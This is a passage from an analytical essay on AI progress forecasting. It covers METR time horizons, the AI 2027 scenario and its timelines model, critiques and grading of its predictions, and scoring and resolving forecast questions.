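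One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may not be the right measure. It covers much more than software, and converting it into hours means extending METR's scale beyond 16 hours, where METR considered its own measurements unreliable. This objection is strong against the figure of 26.7 hours. It is weaker against the matched comparison, because even if the conversion were too high by a factor of three, the benchmark horizon would still be 11 times OpenAI's.

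Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Its released models are not far ahead on the ECI, where Claude Fable 5.1 came just behind Astra. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress on clearly defined tasks was running at 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But faster benchmark progress can't show that the gains carry over to work. Anthropic's internal index doesn't show this either, because it measures how much of the work Claude leads rather than how often it succeeds at tasks of a given length. Naam criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence.

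The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment doesn't work. Impossible tasks cap the success rate, just as faulty questions cap the score on a benchmark. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. That would halve the gap but leave most of it unexplained.

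A company could test whether benchmark gains carry over by setting aside a few hundred past research tasks of different lengths. It would time its own staff on them, remove any that nobody could finish, keep the rest out of training data, and run every new model on the same set. Naam would be right if the benchmark horizon grew eightfold while the horizon on these tasks did not double. If the two grew at about the same rate, the gains would carry over, even with a constant 33-fold gap between them. The company would have to choose 50% or 80% reliability in advance, since the results in OpenAI's data differ so much between the two. It would also need to add longer tasks before models solved most of the set, and run some models on both the old and new tasks to link the results.

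## AI 2027: a dated scenario and an adjustable model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to replace vague stories about AI progress with dated ones. Published in April 2025, it describes the next few years through an invented company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI becomes better at coding than any human engineer, and superintelligence follows within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and said that their goal was predictive accuracy.

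AI 2027 also comes with a computer model that turns assumptions about trends into probabilities for when AI will automate coding. The scenario gives fixed figures and dates that can turn out wrong, but the model is much harder to refute because it can give almost any date, depending on the assumptions.

### A scenario faster than its authors expected

The scenario's main date, 2027, was the mode, or single most likely year, but the medians were later. At launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already moved his median to 2028. It suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. The median can be years later than the mode because AGI could easily arrive decades after the most likely year, but not decades before it.

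If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the scenario will be false. But Alexander gave events that fast a one-in-five chance on the day it was published, so he had already predicted that it would probably be false. The ending is therefore a poor test of the authors' judgement, and the smaller predictions along the way are a better one. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers compared the old mode, or most likely date, with a new median and so exaggerated how far the group had pushed its dates back.

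### From time horizons to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, built the model to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all of its best engineer's coding, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions works like this:

1. Start with the 80% time horizon of the best public model in March 2025, which was 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, and Eli Lifland's was ten years.
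3. Choose a doubling time. Their median was 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9.
4. Decide whether later doublings will take less time, the same time or more.
5. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtract about one because companies have better models than they release, and shorten the result to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

A computer repeats this calculation thousands of times with values drawn from the ranges. The median was 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic, though Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039. The second version starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds estimates of how long it will take to get from success on the benchmark to real work. It gave 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic, and 2032 for three outside forecasters. Lifland's overall forecast was 2030, because he expected the forecasting models to be missing something.

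The fourth step matters most in the simpler version. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40–45% to a superexponential curve, which is one that grows faster than any exponential. In theirs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. In general, the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the one before. Other superexponential curves keep accelerating without reaching infinity.

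For example, growing from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 working months (240 hours) takes 9.9 doublings, and growing to Lifland's ten working years (20,000 hours) takes 16.3. Before the adjustments in the fifth step, the waits from March 2025 are:

| How doublings change | Months to 240 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
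| Each 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| Each 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| Each 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates of the required horizon differed by a factor of more than 80. That difference amounts to more than two years on the exponential curve but only about eight months on their superexponential curve.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main points was that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends on neither the starting horizon nor the required one, so the choice of this curve largely determines the answer. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. In the example above, the same change adds 36 doublings, which would take more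 than 13 years at a steady pace but delay Lifland's threshold by only eight months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last.

titotal also objected that the first version of the model treated the 10% as certain. The table shows how much that matters, since changing it to 5% or 15% moves Lifland's threshold by 14 months in one direction or nine in the other. The data couldn't settle the question either. titotal fitted METR's 11 data points with this curve and with a different superexponential one, and both fitted well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. This is the S-curve problem in reverse, because early data can't locate the date of infinity any better than they can locate a ceiling.

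Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons for expecting the doublings to get shorter. The doubling time seemed to have halved in 2024, though there were few data points. For people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks also seems a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal replied that many curves fit a recent speed-up, and that long tasks could be especially hard for AI because it has fewer examples of them to learn from.

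Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. One correction concerned a widely shared graph that did not represent the model. But he defended using judgement where there was no data, and called the model the "least bad" one available. He also said that without the superexponential curve, but with everything else unchanged, the model would still give a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. This is possible because the model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which makes even its "exponential" curve accelerate.

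So the curve didn't determine the answer by itself, but titotal was right that the early dates came mostly from judgement. The model's later history supports this. A revision in May 2025 moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to February 2029, mainly because it better accounted for diminishing returns to research. A coding error, discovered later, had shifted the second version's median by about nine months. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both versions and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. When a reader set that model's horizons to grow exponentially with effective training compute, the date moved to 2042.

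### 65%, 75% or 84% of the predicted pace

The scenario is easier to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened, using a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means a quantity moved as fast as predicted. A quantity that was predicted to double twice in a year but doubled only once would score 0.5.

The accuracy of the scenario's predictions varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, was to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

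The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58–66%, and their headline figure was 65%. The methods differ because a simple mean gives more weight to categories with more predictions. If the seven compute predictions had averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would have averaged about 58%, and the overall mean would be high mostly because so many of the predictions were about compute.

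These differences change the forecast dates. In the scenario, AI begins to improve itself rapidly around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 84% of that pace, this would happen after 25 months, in May 2027. At 65% it would happen in December 2027, and at 58% in April 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo have a good reason for averaging by category, since they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies buy. They explained the choice only when they published the results, though it helps that the method they chose made their scenario look worse.

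Time horizons have a similar problem. Progress was at 0.66 of the predicted pace when measured against the originally published curve, but at 1.04 when measured against a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures and explained that the published curve contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer measure of a public prediction, because readers in April 2025 could see only the published curve.

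By July 2026, the authors had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures. Dropping them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but less sense for judging the forecasters, because the SWE-bench prediction was still wrong. The authors also wondered whether they should have measured public interest in AI differently, after the survey they had chosen produced their largest error. AI does seem more prominent than it was a year earlier, as they say, but anyone can find a better measure after their prediction has failed.

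### Counting "emerging" predictions

An independent tracker has sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions by status. In spring 2026 it counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. So 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the predictions that are not yet testable raises that share to 61%, and excluding the emerging ones as well raises it to 87%. Confirmed predictions alone make up 26% of the full list.

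The "emerging" category is the hardest to interpret. The tracker's maintainer wrote that most of the capability predictions were running late, yet only four of the 53 predictions were marked "behind". Some predictions were also much easier than others. Lifland and Kokotajlo called one of theirs easy because it was already true when they published it. A count gives that prediction the same weight as the tracker's most striking success, a warning about AI hacking that came true about a year early, when Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws.

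The sharpest disagreement was about uplift, or how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. One critic pointed out that this was the most important quantity in the scenario and that Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded its progress at only 17% of the predicted pace. They replied that uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. They had lowered their estimate for early 2025 after a METR trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

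Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5 over a period, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Progress was exactly on pace measured from the real starting point, but zero measured from the scenario's. The authors' reply is reasonable as a claim about the trend, but the critic's point still matters for the date, because AI that starts from a lower level will take longer to reach the level where it transforms research.

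Uplift is also a poor quantity to grade because nobody can observe it directly. For programming alone, estimates in 2026 ranged from 1.04, the low end of a METR study that probably underestimated uplift, to 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April. The scenario predicted an uplift of 1.9 for AI software research by the end of 2026, and a grader could use estimates this far apart to support almost any verdict on that prediction.

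### From late 2029 to mid-2028, and then to 2027

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and then much earlier during 2026. From December 2025, their main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their median dates were:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
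| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April change. METR had released a new task suite and results for new models, and the authors shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings. At four months each, they account for about six of the roughly 18 months by which his median moved.

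The shorter doubling time was a response to measurements, but the lower requirement was a judgement about what those measurements mean. Someone else could have concluded that the requirement should be higher, because a model with a 12-hour horizon still couldn't replace an engineer for a day. The update doesn't specify which failures by Opus 4.6 would have led Kokotajlo to raise the requirement.

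In August, Lifland and colleagues reduced their reliance on the required horizon, partly because nobody knew what it should be and partly because people disagreed so much about superexponential growth. They added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. The simple form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, the level needed at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The 3.6-month doubling time suggested by Anthropic's staff surveys would give November 2027.

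All three methods in the full model gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results first. But because he chose the inputs for all three, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters. The authors admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple model's output before setting his own uplift figures.

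Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, because it requires AIs that a company would choose over the best human researchers. Lifland's forecast had changed greatly, since his August median for the easier milestone was January 2030. The main cause was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which they took to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. By their reckoning, that was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the closely related prediction about uplift had been one of the furthest behind.

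### Updating and accommodation

Forecasters should change their forecasts after new evidence, but doing so can look exactly like accommodation, which is adjusting a theory to fit whatever happened. One difference is whether the forecaster counts the old forecast as a failure. Lifland and colleagues did so in November, when they reported that even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by that month, and discussed why the model had been wrong. If the estimate of 1.7 is right, the odds of a rival model that had given such a speed-up a 20% chance should rise relative to Kokotajlo's by a factor of at least five. However, METR's own range for the total speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.

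They then kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is a correct way to update if the model is sound. But an observation to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence that something in the model is wrong, and the remaining futures come from its least tested part. The authors also relied on simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

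Another difference is whether the revisions could have gone either way. A forecaster who expects to lower a probability next month should lower it now, so possible future revisions, weighted by likelihood, must average zero. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and expects one of two equally likely pieces of news next month. If one would raise the forecast to 40%, the other must lower it to 20%.

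Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasting records allow this test. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, from about 2070 to 2027. It then moved later four times, reaching December 2030 in January 2026, and he has moved his forecasts earlier three times since. If each move were equally likely to go in either direction, there would be only about a 5% chance that a series of 11 would change direction two times or fewer. Lifland's record has similar streaks. This suggests that both tend to react too slowly, making several small changes where one larger change would have been better.

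That evidence is fairly weak. The rule is about averages, so a forecaster can reasonably expect many small delays as uneventful months go by, balanced by a small chance of a big move to an earlier date. The rule also applies strictly only to the probability of a fixed event, but the authors have used several milestones. Some of the early medians are reconstructions from statements like "30% by 2040". The record does count against the suspicion that the authors treat all news as a reason for shorter timelines, since they spent most of 2025 moving their dates later.

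Since August, the forecasts have explicitly assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The authors' earlier documents had implied an allowance for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they admitted that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them had made no such allowance. The change makes the forecasts clearer, but the dates no longer apply if governments or companies hold development back. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the authors and their critics will have to agree on whether anyone slowed development enough to matter.

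A nearer check is the time horizon at the end of 2026. In a typical run of the original model that keeps pace with the scenario, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. In a run of the newer model at the scenario's speed, it reaches about a working year, nearly 17 times as long. Naam estimated 26.7 hours for the best AI model available in September. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would pass 120 hours around May 2027, five months behind the original model's run and much further behind the newer model's.

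The milestone for 2027 will be harder to check, because it depends on whether a company *would* prefer AIs to the best human researchers. No company is likely to face that choice, and one that could replace its researchers might keep them anyway. The forecast has a date, but it still needs an observable event that everybody would accept as settling it.

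## How forecast questions are written, resolved and scored

AI 2027's milestone about what a company *would* prefer fails what decision analysts call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but didn't know what the forecaster had in mind, could answer it without asking what any of it means.

Most claims about AI need several rewrites before they pass. Here is "AI agents will soon be able to do a month's work", rewritten three times:

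| Version | What the clairvoyant would still have to ask |
|---|---|
| AI agents will soon be able to do a month's work. | When is "soon"? What kind of work? How often must they succeed? |
| By the end of 2027, AI agents will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take a person a month. | Which tasks? Is a month 160 working hours or 720 hours? Who measures it? |
| By the end of 2027, METR will report a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours. | On which task suite? What if METR gives only a lower bound, or stops measuring? |
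| At midnight UTC on 31 December 2027, METR's time-horizon page will show a central estimate of at least 160 hours at 50% reliability for a publicly released model, on the suite it labels current. A lower bound counts as an estimate. If METR has added no model since 30 June, the question is void. | Nothing |

The last version works because METR publishes its estimates on one page and labels one version of its method as current. The details about bounds and void questions are resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a prediction came true.

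The final version is more precise, but it is no longer about a month's work in general. Even if a question passes the clairvoyance test, its answer can be poor evidence about the claim that inspired the question. For example, AI could reach 160 hours on METR's tasks and still need constant supervision in a real company, as Naam would expect.

Whoever rewrites a claim to make it testable also chooses what it means. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in a form that could be judged true or false, then gave it about a 6% chance. Anthropic could reply that it had meant something easier to achieve. Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished the prediction had been more precise and had included earlier milestones.

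### Scoring a probability

Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, like one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026, and Todd counts the forecast as badly wrong. There are two standard ways to score a forecast like this:

- **The Brier score** is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Todd's score is 0.93², or 0.86. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.
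- **The logarithmic score** is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Todd's score is ln 0.07, or −2.66. Zero is perfect and there is no worst possible score.

Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 and −0.69.

Forecasters get their best expected result on both scores by stating the probability they believe. If they believe the chance is q but say p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. If Todd had said 1%, the Brier score would have risen only to 0.98, while the logarithmic score would have dropped to −4.6.

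The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is also the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. A rival who had said 28% would have scored −1.27, which is 1.39 better than Todd, and 1.39 is the logarithm of 4, the likelihood ratio in the rival's favour.

One outcome can therefore favour one forecaster over another, but it can't show whether either is calibrated. Forecasters are calibrated if about 7% of the events they call 7% likely happen, about 60% of those they call 60% likely happen, and so on. An event with a 7% chance happens about one time in 14, so a single occurrence could be chance. If a calibrated forecaster made 100 separate forecasts at 7%, we would expect about seven of the events to happen, give or take two or three, and 15 would be good evidence that the forecasts were too low.

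### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, ran a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. The 421 participants were mostly people who followed it online, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Participants could also give an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer:

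| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 25% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
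| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The nearly perfect median forecast for FrontierMath overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because it combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open, and the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

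Participants' revenue forecasts were the furthest off. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many participants expected it to double or triple. Even tripling would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual figure, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those medians is 0.258 and the average logarithmic score is −0.715, so a forecaster who gave 50% for all three would have scored slightly better.

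Across all seven numerical questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the result, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. But those 906 intervals were forecasts of only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown threefold instead of almost fivefold, dozens of people would have looked better calibrated.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people with longer timelines, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.39). The survey therefore provided little evidence about which group is right about the 2030s, partly because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they mean much.

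### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey despite overestimating most of the benchmarks and predicting revenue of only $17 billion. In January 2026, Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra went a little higher in case the faster recent trend was real.

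In March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. If the upper half of the January forecast is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, it gave a horizon that long only about a 1% chance. Within two months, Cotra had come to expect an outcome that was very unlikely under the original forecast, which suggests that the original range was too narrow.

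The January forecast may still turn out less wrong than Cotra thought. Faisal reports a time horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. That would put it at the 80th percentile of the January forecast, which gave a one-in-five chance of a result at least that high. But if the human times are off by as much as ErnestScribbler considered, a true horizon of 24 hours could be measured as anything from 10 to 55 hours, which is wider than Cotra's whole range.

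Other forecasts in the same post did better. Cotra expected a record score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September. But the revenue forecast looks too low again. Cotra expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $110 billion a year in December, and Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

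Cotra also listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed all ten. AI had clearly managed two of the easier five. Claude had beaten a Pokémon game, and several AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A trashy visual novel was probably within reach, a four-minute film was close, and it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder five, AI had not planned a wedding, made a festival-quality film, written a very good game or matched top players at a new game.

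The fifth was to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers. Cotra had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, and judged that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit". A clairvoyant could not have resolved the forecast without asking whether the mathematics or the writing mattered.

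Even clear answers to all ten questions would be weak evidence about calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes five forecasts at 80% has a 33% chance of getting all five right, a 41% chance of getting four right and a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right.

### Too slow, and sometimes too fast

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), AI experts and the public, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median forecasts for METR's longest 80% horizon by the end of the year were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before it closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

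Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. The superforecasters' median was therefore close to METR's original trend, although METR had already reported a doubling time of about four months for the period since 2023. At the four-month rate, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours. Todd, who was on the same panel, predicted 6 hours.

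Mythos Preview passed only the public's median, but later models have almost certainly passed the other two. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly 8 hours, within Todd's range of 5 to 9.

Todd compared forecasts over 18 months and found that nearly everyone underestimated the speed of AI progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. Todd did too, predicting in August 2025 that the FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, when it was actually 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize ones. OpenAI published a solution to such a problem 28 years earlier. Company leaders were the main group who were too optimistic, though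 Todd thinks only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes prominent people look much worse at forecasting. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But five is a tiny sample, and the site selects the "loudest" predictions, which are often extreme, so we should expect a low success rate. Todd's comparison has the opposite problem, because it includes some of Todd's own forecasts and the others weren't chosen at random.

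Some overestimates are better documented. The AI Digest participants' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and they expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was. Epoch AI's analyst had expected a score above 50% on FrontierMath in 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections, in a year when outside forecasters had set their revenue estimates too low.

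Older forecasts also have a mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU, and superforecasters underestimated it most. An analysis published by the funder Open Philanthropy found that participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated benchmark progress, but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that an early survey of 352 AI scientists, covering 32 milestones, had got the overall pace "just right".

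People have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks fairly consistently, but their errors on other measures have gone in both directions. The claim that "people always underestimate AI" is therefore too simple. Anyone who makes it should say which measures it covers, because otherwise they can keep defending it by choosing whichever measure grew fastest.

### When the measure changes before the deadline

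Four of the five benchmark questions in the AI Digest survey had complications in how they were resolved. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecasting period, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The OSWorld result went from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI first published the analysis. The Cybench result covered 39 of the 40 tasks, and the RE-Bench result five of seven. For FrontierMath, the 24% starting value came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

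Sometimes a question can't be resolved as written because the source it relies on disappears. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* was about a contest for programs that imitate human conversation. The contest stopped after 2019, and the question resolved as ambiguous.

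The same silver medal is part of a much more popular question. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when a single system would be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal
- work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to in tricky sentences
- beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
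- explore every room of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice

Critics argue that a developer could meet these criteria by training one model on all four tasks, even if that model isn't general at all. They also argue that a far more capable system could fail because its training data included too many SAT exams, or because a judge in the Turing test asked for something its developer had trained it to refuse.

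The median answer was December 2026 in an early Metaculus snapshot, October 2027 in late October 2025 and June 2028 in a Metaculus snapshot from 2026. So the date moved 18 months later while AI was generally beating forecasts. Users may have become more pessimistic about general AI, or they may have realised how hard it would be for any system to satisfy the question's exact wording. We can't tell which from the median alone.

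When no measurement can settle a question, people can decide the answer. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" for this purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked whether more than half of its own panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. This nearly guarantees an answer, but it makes the question partly about the panel. The question also still needs a definition of AGI. The main text of the institute's post requires AI to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote says "top human performance".

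Forecasts about votes are also easy to misread. If panellists expect 30% of the panel to say that AGI exists, they are predicting a vote share, not giving AGI a 30% chance. They might be nearly certain that the vote will fail. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error involving this kind of question.

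The 10 to 12 METR staff who answered an internal poll around the end of 2025 gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Both forecasts applied only if METR was still reporting something like its current measure, which they gave roughly a 60% chance.

The condition makes the answers hard to interpret because METR was most likely to lose its measure if AI improved so quickly that METR ran out of difficult tasks. In the extreme case, where the measure would fail only if the horizon had already passed 16 hours, the overall chance of passing 16 hours would be 40% + 60% × 68%, or about 81%. If the failure were unrelated to AI progress, the chance would be 68%.

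It isn't clear whether the condition has been met. METR reported horizons in November, but Kinniment and colleagues used a new set of tasks, and part of their update's title was about how hard measurement was becoming. Whoever resolves the poll has to decide whether the new measure is similar enough to the old one. If they decide after looking at the result, their view of AI progress could affect the decision.

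### Who grades, and what they choose to grade

Air Street Capital, a firm that invests in AI companies, publishes the State of AI Report every year. Each edition contains about ten predictions for the following year and grades for the previous edition's predictions. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

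The report's team both writes the questions and grades the answers. To reduce the risk of bias, it publishes a reason for every verdict and never edits the original wording. It also counts a prediction as a miss if the event happens after the deadline, as it did with its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year.

Partial grades give a grader the most room to be generous. The success rate would be 48% if they all counted as misses and 67% if they all counted as hits. The choice matters most for the latest set, from 2025, in which half of the ten forecasts were graded partial. Results by subject are even less reliable. The report scored 38% on investment, but that covers only four forecasts, so changing one miss to a hit would raise it to 63%.

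The larger problem is that this record doesn't include probabilities. If the team thought each prediction had a 50% chance, 33 hits out of 69 (48%) would be about right, but if it was 90% sure of each one, the same record would show that it was very overconfident. The team says it prefers unlikely events because predicting that nothing unusual will happen is too easy. That is a good reason to choose bold questions, but readers can't judge the 48% hit rate without a probability for each prediction or a rival's answers to the same questions.

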